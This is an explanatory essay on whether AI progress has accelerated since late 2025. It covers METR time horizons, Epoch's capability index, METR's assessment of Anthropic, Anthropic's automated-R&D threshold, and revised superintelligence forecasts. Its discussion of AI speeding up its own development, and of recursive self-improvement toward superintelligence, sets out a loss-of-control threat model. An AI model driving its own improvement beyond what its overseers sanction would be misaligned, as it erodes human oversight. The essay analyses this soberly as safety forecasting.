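# Has AI progress really sped up? Telling a real inflection point from the perception of one

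## What an inflection point is and how AI progress is measured

An inflection point in AI progress is the date of a lasting change in how fast AI systems improve. Since late 2025, employees of AI companies, software developers and some organisations that test models have said that one has passed. If they are right, forecasts based on older data underestimate future progress. If progress sped up because AI systems now help build their successors, it may well keep accelerating.

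In arguments about whether AI progress has sped up, two kinds of evidence often seem to conflict. Staff at an AI company say that everything changed in a few weeks, when a new model arrived and they began handing it work they used to do themselves. But on a chart of the company's test scores by model release date, the points from those weeks lie on nearly the same straight line as the earlier ones. Quite possibly both are right, because models can suddenly become more useful while their scores rise at the usual pace. The staff could also be wrong, or could know something that the chart leaves out, and we need some definitions to tell these cases apart.

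### Jumps, breaks and thresholds

Suppose someone scores the best available model every three months, and the top score has risen 4 points each time. The table shows three ways the series might continue. In each, something happens between the third and fourth readings.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 100 | 104 | 108 | 118 | 122 | 126 |
| Trend break | 100 | 104 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 132 |
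| Threshold crossing | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 | 120 |
| Can the last model do a job that needs 110? | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

In a level jump, the score rises once by more than the usual 4 points a quarter, here by 10, and then returns to the old rate, so the model stays 6 points above the old trend line. In a trend break, the rate changes from 4 points a quarter to 8, so the lead over the old line grows by 4 points each quarter. Only a trend break is an inflection point. In a threshold crossing, the score stays on trend but reaches the level a particular job requires, say 110, so a person who gave up on the model in the autumn finds in the winter that it does the job.

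At the fourth reading, the series with the jump is higher than the one with the break, 118 against 116. Later readings separate them, though real series are so short and noisy that telling the two apart takes statistical tests. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that, on public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, with the same rate of progress before and after. That argument is hard to sustain once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and the latest of them raise the estimated ratio of new slope to old from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A jump and a break can also happen together. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering,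 with their predecessors and reports a one-off gain followed by a trend two to three times as steep.

Mathematicians use "inflection point" more strictly, for a point where a curve's curvature changes sign. On an S-shaped curve, this is the midpoint, where growth is fastest and begins to slow. People in the AI industry use the term to mean nearly the opposite. An exponential curve always bends upwards, so it has no inflection point.

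### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, publishes a widely shared chart of their time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how these are calculated. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at any task length. The agent's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

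Suppose a model succeeds on about 92% of ten-minute tasks, 75% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 25% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is four hours, but its 80% horizon, read from a curve through those success rates, is only about 42 minutes. Anyone quoting a horizon therefore has to say which one they mean.

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do by how long they take a person. It has little to do with how long the agent can run by itself, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. The person used for comparison is more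 like a new hire than someone who knows the project, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most paid work lacks.

The pace of progress is measured by how fast the horizon doubles, which depends partly on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and 131 on the new one. The intervals are wide (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161), and the two calculations did not use exactly the same models. The trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. A change of tasks can therefore make the measured trend steeper even if progress has not sped up.

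METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January task set. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). One new task was to design an evaluation that METR's own researchers would want, and they judged none of the AI designs useful. The familiar exponential trend is therefore a finding about work that a computer can check.

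How far measured time horizons carry over to other work is in dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, and finds the extrapolated ones 33 times as long at 80% success. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October. The slower growth bears on whether progress has accelerated, but the gap alone does not, since one horizon can be much longer than another while both grow at the same rate.

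### One scale for many benchmarks

The other main measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, into one long scale. Epoch AI estimates that a single benchmark is useful for only one to three years before the best models score too near the top to be distinguished.

The idea behind it is item response theory, Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* being one short introduction: a family of mathematical models that connect a trait nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge, with the answers people give to test questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends it for AI because it separates the difficulty of a test from the ability of whoever takes it. In a common version,

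chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. For a given a, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. With a = 1, it rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and falls to 27% when ability is one unit below.

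*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. It writes a model's average score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. In an invented example, three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 each take an easy test and a hard one.

| Capability | Easy test (D = 0) | Hard test (D = 4) |
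|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |

Each model is one unit better than the last. Someone who watches only the easy test sees a gain of 15 points followed by a gain of 7 and concludes that progress is slowing, while someone who watches only the hard test sees 7 and then 15 and concludes that it is speeding up. Both apparent changes come from the shape of the tests' score curves, since the models improved at a steady pace. It makes sense to compare the slopes of different years only after fitting all the scores together, which removes this distortion.

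Ho and colleagues fitted a capability scale to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses no dates, so a bend in the plot of capability against time does not come from an assumption about the pace of progress. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary (Epoch AI places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), but stretching the scale multiplies every slope by the same factor, so the ratio between slopes stays the same and "twice as fast as before" is still meaningful. In their data, the slope rose from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 after, a ratio of 1.95.

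Steady progress on this scale can mean rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, and that the average gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long each year, or a doubling about every four months. A company's chart can therefore show a straight line while the length of task its staff can delegate grows from an hour to a working day within a year, which is a large change for anyone whose tasks fall in that range.

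The ECI's weak point is that it reduces capability to a single number. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on an image-understanding benchmark, so an index can rise faster because a company has concentrated on the skills it covers. The ECI also departs from strict item response theory by using average scores instead of individual answers. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would count its material twice.

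Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses it as its main public evidence. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR puts growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. The choice of models affects the estimate about as much as the choice of tests.

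Some measures use no test questions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss does not capture anything the model learns later, during reinforcement learning, when developers teach it to write code and solve science problems.

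### Four kinds of speedup

Test scores describe models. Staff usually talk about their own work, and there the word "speedup" covers at least four quantities.

Speed uplift is how many times faster AI makes people at the tasks they now do. Value uplift is how many times more valuable AI makes their total output. The two differ because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks much faster. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. The speed uplift on that task is very large, but the dashboard adds little to the project, and nobody would have built it without AI. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how the question was worded. These are self-reports from a sample with a very low response rate, so the gap between the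 answers is more informative than either figure.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective output. One way to measure it without relying on opinions is to give everyone the same task and compare how quickly they reach the same result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, each with a randomly assigned AI model. Participants with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. This figure is relative to working with the older model, and a comparison with people working without AI would give a different one.

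Overall speedup is the factor by which capability progress is faster than before. It is the only one of the four quantities that a trend break in the ECI would show directly. It combines all causes, so attribution, which means working out how much is due to AI labour, computing power or new training methods, is a separate task. An employee could honestly quote very different figures for these quantities, as a calculation by Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR illustrates, though some colleagues disagree with it. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that coding used to fill half of a researcher's time, Kwa gets a researcher uplift of about 2.8x. From that he derives an overall speedup due to AI of only about 1.8x, because research also needs computing power.

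### From a model to a public belief

Most people have never seen an ECI chart. They encounter a communicated perception, which is a belief that AI has reached an inflection point, passed on through statements rather than measurements. The belief changes as people repeat it.

The perception of a speedup begins when somebody uses a model. Companies improve their models more or less continuously but release them in steps, so a user can see several months of progress in one afternoon, and steady progress will feel like a jump. Users also judge a model by their own tasks and through the software around it, so better software might feel like the same kind of jump even if the model hasn't changed. The perception can also partly reflect real progress, because company staff often work with models that the public charts do not yet include.

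A survey reduces this experience to one number, which depends partly on how the question is worded. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Memory and enthusiasm also distort these reports. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Companies also choose their public wording carefully. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts Anthropic's public "not yet by a factor of 2" with a private central estimate just below two.

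The audience gets an even shorter version. METR's conclusion about Anthropic concerned capabilities on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR said that 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise it. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the company as developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", omitting both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Other stories add to the findings. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes a METR researcher who, after the release of one of the group's charts, wrote to old college friends that the future would be "totally insane and chaotic", and then posted the note on social media. This is a sincere forecast by someone who knows the data, but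 it goes beyond what a chart of task lengths can show. Readers who try a new model after such a story already expect to be amazed, and some of them will go on to write similar stories.

### Four positions

Some people think AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR leans towards this view and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Others agree that progress is faster but credit new training methods and more computing power, which fits Epoch AI's finding that three of its four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. A third view is that progress has continued at the same pace but models have crossed a threshold of usefulness, which would fit many developers' accounts of late 2025. Sceptics think the data show no lasting acceleration, and that a one-off jump, a new set of tests or a few unusual data points can explain the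 apparent speed-up.

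## The case that AI is now speeding up its own development

People who hold this view claim that models have improved faster since late 2025, and that the main reason is now that AI helps the people who build it. The second claim matters more for the future. A company that buys more chips or finds a better training method progresses faster for a while, then has to buy or find something else. But if better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the pace could keep rising without any new outside input. The best evidence for both claims is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

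### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project. According to Bot Mutiny, they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR, which includes pretraining and reinforcement learning metrics, analyses of how much AI speeds up the company's work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also mentions employee surveys but notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR seems to have mostly analysed numbers that Anthropic had produced.

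Even so, METR had two kinds of data that public charts lack. Its scores included unreleased models, which extend the record at the recent end, where a change of slope would show. It also had figures for inputs such as chips and staff, without which it is very hard to say why progress sped up.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. One member of the team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and on 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. A finding of rapid acceleration could help the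 company with investors and hurt it with regulators, so it is hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred.

### The change in slope

METR's headline finding is that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks has about doubled. Brinsa notes that this was the judgement of most of the METR staff on the project, so some may have disagreed.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR estimates that the yearly gain rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the old rate was exactly 15, that interval puts the new rate between about 22 and 42 points a year.

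METR compared recent progress with a period that was already fast, so a slow baseline doesn't explain the speedup it estimated. In the scores that Ho and colleagues collected for the original index, the pace roughly doubled in April 2024, a month after METR's baseline begins. If both estimates are right, Anthropic's models are now improving three to four times as fast as models did before that date. This figure is rough because the two estimates use different models and tests.

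The confidence interval covers the noise in the data under one method of analysis. When METR repeated the calculation with other defensible methods, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to 新智元, the result depends heavily on how one estimates the difficulty of the tests. The best models now score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, and near the maximum, a small difference in score reflects a large difference in capability. In the simplest form of the ECI's formula, going from 95% to 97% on a test takes over six times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 52%. A few faulty questions, or a small error in estimating the difficulty of the hardest test, can therefore change the slope considerably. METR has the same problem with public models. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues found that these models' capabilities were "getting harder to measure" even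 as they improved rapidly.

At 1.1, there would barely be an inflection point. The AECI is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic sped up, but rather weak evidence of how much.

The ratio also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the gap. The first is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which could make the old slope look too flat and the change too large. In that case, 1.4 would be closer to the truth. The second is that rival companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so including their scores distorts the comparison and the Anthropic-only figure is better. It is also possible that Anthropic sped up more than its competitors did, in which case both numbers are right and the doubling applies only to Anthropic.

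### How much of the speedup comes from AI

To find the cause, METR looked at changes in training compute, hiring, data and algorithms. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Developers have used more compute nearly every year, so the old slope already includes the effect of that growth. Compute could make the slope steeper only by growing faster than before. Anthropic redacted the evidence for METR's conclusion, along with most of what METR found most informative.

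METR is much less sure of its positive estimate. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR would not be surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. With the same 80% share, AI alone would then make progress about 1.24 times as fast, a useful productivity gain, or 2.6 times as fast, a radical change in how quickly one company can advance.

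The 80% figure is also for October 2026, not the whole year. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic had reached a similar view in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup came from other factors, but believed its models had become "a key factor in the faster trends continuing".

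But the 1.9 is an average for the whole period since October 2025. If AI's contribution grew a lot during those months, then either the other causes faded as AI's help increased, or the pace at the end of the period was higher than the average. The second would support this position, since a feedback loop should make the pace rise. The AECI probably has too few models to show which happened.

Crediting AI with most of a speedup is a much weaker claim than saying that Claude is designing its successor. METR found that AI cannot yet make major advances on its own in the parts of training that matter most, though researchers saw "signs of life". But AI can speed up research without working alone. If a researcher chooses the experiment and AI writes the code, launches the run and analyses the results, the next experiment can start sooner, even though a person made every important decision.

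METR says it could be wrong in either direction. The true acceleration could be higher, for instance if full automation is closer than it seems, or lower if causes other than AI contributed more than METR thinks or Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The 80% is best read as the considered judgment of people who saw far more than anyone else outside the company.

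### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had decided in advance how large a speedup should raise concern. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the dangers the company watches for and how it plans to respond, includes a threshold for automated research. Zinner describes two ways to reach it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think it is close to having. The second is "dramatically accelerated" progress.

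This second test requires the pace of progress to double, which Anthropic notes is not the same as researchers' productivity doubling. A year has to bring as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. For the baseline, the company considers both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

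In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In Cotra's view, METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before meets the requirement on pace. METR also thinks AI is probably the main reason they are still advancing so fast, which Cotra says more than meets the requirement on cause, since Anthropic requires only that this be plausible.

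Her argument is strong on the cause, but on the pace it is closer to being as likely wrong as right. METR's central estimate on the AECI is 1.9, just under 2, with a wide interval on both sides. The choice of baseline could also count against her. METR compared the past year with an average over nineteen months, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI. If progress was faster than average during some long stretch of those nineteen months, the ratio of the past year's pace to that stretch's is below 1.9. But the policy also counts expected acceleration, so it can apply before the measured ratio reaches 2.

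METR had a similar disagreement with Anthropic about the summer. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the risk report. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that those models had not crossed the threshold.

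Anthropic's own statements then changed within days. On 2 November, it wrote in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks. There it wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day, it amended the prospectus again and announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

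The last two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, because one is about a single released model and the other is about where the company expects its research to go. Anthropic wrote that it based its determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. Cotra and Anthropic now agree that the threshold has been met, but Cotra relies on a pace that METR has measured, while Anthropic relies partly on forecasts it has not published. The company has not named the future models or said how much acceleration it expects from them.

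It makes sense to let expectations count because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for scores to clearly show an acceleration will act late. Anthropic admitted in the November filings that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a threshold that a company can meet with a forecast gives outsiders weaker evidence than one that requires measurement, since they have to trust the forecast.

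### Who changed their minds

The most dramatic revision came from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows. The group's forecasts had changed repeatedly for most of the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would occur between late 2027 and mid-2029.

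By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The reasons for the change included a faster trend in METR's time horizons and the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

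Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather replace all its human researchers with automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the six, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, reacted to the new forecast with fear, sadness and anger, according to 新智元.

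Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's figures to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the speedup from AI five months ahead of the scenario. But they had earlier found that AI progress itself was behind the scenario. If models are less capable than the scenario predicted and yet speed up research more, then either AI of a given ability helps researchers more than the scenario assumed, or METR's estimate is too high. Progress since the summer could also have brought models closer to the scenario. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

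Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had predicted a much smaller speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, according to Mowshowitz. That makes METR's conclusion a little more credible, since the team was not looking for a factor of 2.

In April, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as making its staff work four times as fast. The author promised to "radically shorten" his timelines if he came to believe it. Cotra now calculates that doubling overall progress would take a researcher uplift of perhaps ten times, and Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Anyone who accepts both METR's doubling and Cotra's calculation therefore has to accept an uplift far above the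 fourfold one that Redwood's post called very unlikely.

Mowshowitz was not surprised and was puzzled that so many others were. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and people inside the companies had been warning for months that progress was accelerating. On this view, anyone who changed their forecast a lot in November had been ignoring evidence since the summer.

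The revised forecasts show that well-informed people take METR's work seriously, but they add little independent evidence that METR is right. The AI Futures Project cites METR's assessment as its main reason for changing its dates, and Cotra's argument also starts from that assessment. If METR has overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it, these forecasts will be wrong too.

### What should happen in 2027

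If AI is already causing most of the speedup, better AI should speed up progress further. Suppose a company's models improve by 30 points in a year, and every 30 points make its research twice as fast. The next 30 points then take six months and the 30 after that take three. If this continued, infinitely many such steps would fit into two years. No real company could keep this up for long, but the example shows why people who believe in a feedback loop predict such near dates.

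The feedback loop could also be weaker, because each further improvement takes more work as researchers use up the easy ideas, a problem that Cotra also discusses. If each doubling of the pace required twice as many points as the last, every doubling would take a full year. If AI's help only just made up for the growing difficulty, the pace would stay at its new level, and progress would continue in a straight line after the trend break of October 2025. METR's finding that the pace of progress has roughly doubled isn't enough by itself to determine which of these cases Anthropic is in.

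Lorica reports that METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious one, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These dates are close to those of Lifland and colleagues.

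If this position is right, the AECI should rise by clearly more than 29 points over the coming year, even if training compute grows no faster than before. A gain of about 29 would mean that the faster pace had lasted but that any loop is weak. A return to 15 would suggest that METR had caught a temporary burst, or had credited AI with a speedup that had some other cause.

A deliberate slowdown would spoil the test, and there are signs of one. At the end of November, OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for a slower pace, but did not commit to specific measures. According to an Ars Technica story summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic has delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. If capabilities advance slowly in 2027, forecasters will have to work out how much of the slowdown was deliberate.

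## The case that training methods and compute explain the faster progress

AI progress also sped up in 2024, when AI was still too weak at programming to help AI researchers much. People who credit training methods and compute for the recent speedup think it has the same kind of cause. In their view, companies found better ways to train models and spent heavily on them, and AI's own help with research was a smaller factor.

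### The speedup of 2024

Until 2024, most of a model's ability came from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which it had trained with much more reinforcement learning than earlier models. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones.

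In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested whether progress had changed pace. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from several maths benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing code. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Two others allowed the pace to change once, one by fitting a separate line to reasoning models and the other by letting the line bend at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upwards throughout, some only slightly. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

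A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the first few models, predicted the scores of models from the next six months, and recorded the error. It then repeated the process, adding one model each time, until none were left. It also tried four ways of choosing the data points, such as counting only models that set a record, or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the main conclusions held for all four.

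Progress clearly sped up on every measure except WeirdML V2. On those measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep as the line for other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line for all models gave the best predictions.

We would expect two straight lines if companies adopted a better method once, whereas a feedback loop should produce a curve that keeps bending. But some of the bending curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the study does not rule out a loop. The curve that predicted best also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because Epoch AI already knew that it was useful to separate out reasoning models. And "reasoning" covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more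 computing power used for each answer. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the timing of the speedup than for its cause.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier analysis, puts the change in the time horizon in October 2024, just after o1-preview, but puts the change in the ECI in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. If the April date is right, o1-preview can't have caused the change in the ECI. The most likely explanation is that the April date is too early. If scores jump and the fitted line can bend but not jump, the line has to bend upward before the jump to reach the higher scores.

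In September 2026, Epoch AI refitted the two trend lines with newer models. The best score had risen by 6 points a year among older types of model and by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 set the record in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, close to the trend line's value of 162.0 for that day. No model in the data beat it over the next two months. The best public models across the industry therefore show one change of pace, in 2024, and no second one in late 2025.

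### Skills that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can mark the answers, such as by checking a maths answer against a known solution or running tests on a piece of code. The three measures that sped up consist largely of maths and programming problems, so they test the skills that the new method trains most directly. They overlap too much to count as three independent findings.

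WeirdML V2 is the exception, even though it also involves code that a computer can score. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their training on such conditions. If so, the speedup may be limited to some kinds of programming, since skill gained in one setting carried over poorly to another. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a real change.

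This limits what we can conclude about overall progress. If a company moves its researchers from hard-to-check skills to easy-to-check ones, its models will improve faster on most benchmarks, even if their total rate of improvement stays the same. Progress may have sped up in writing proofs but hardly at all in judging which theorems are worth proving. That would also weaken a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, since much of research is choosing what to try.

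### Two companies, two dates

If AI progress sped up in 2024, Anthropic's later speedup still needs an explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests that the 2024 speedup was really OpenAI's. OpenAI's models pulled ahead of everyone else's, so for a while its trend was almost the same as the industry's. Anthropic's models show no change of pace in 2024 but a speedup of about the same size in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

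A rough check against Epoch AI's scores supports the second date. Anthropic's best public score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026. So Anthropic's speedup appears on a public index as well as on the company's own. It also seems to be Anthropic's only speedup in this period, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has doubled its pace twice.

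Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its pace of progress changed. This explanation therefore works only if the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than its first use, which is plausible. A comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that progress was fast because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, until they spent about as much on it as on pretraining.

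Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning. With each new model, it uses ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning and three times as much in total. After three models, reinforcement learning takes 37% of the total. A fourth tenfold increase would need more compute than the company has. From then on, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute, and the extra gains stop. By the comment's estimate, such a burst would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

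According to the same comment, some companies had nearly reached that point in 2025. Yet the industry's pace held for another year. Reinforcement learning may have had more room to grow than the comment suggested, or another cause may have sustained the pace as that room ran out. METR's assessment fits the second possibility, since METR thinks AI played a larger role in Anthropic's speedup by October 2026 than at the start.

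### The Mythos jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's index, the AECI, it scored 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier best models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend.

Anthropic estimated that the pace of progress had risen by a factor of 1.86 if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. With the later starting point, the new slope depends almost entirely on the jump.

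Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview attributes the bend to "specific human research advances" made without meaningful help from the AI models of the time. This is direct evidence for the second position, and it comes from a company that could have impressed investors by crediting its own product. But Anthropic did not say what the advances were, so nobody outside the company can check the claim.

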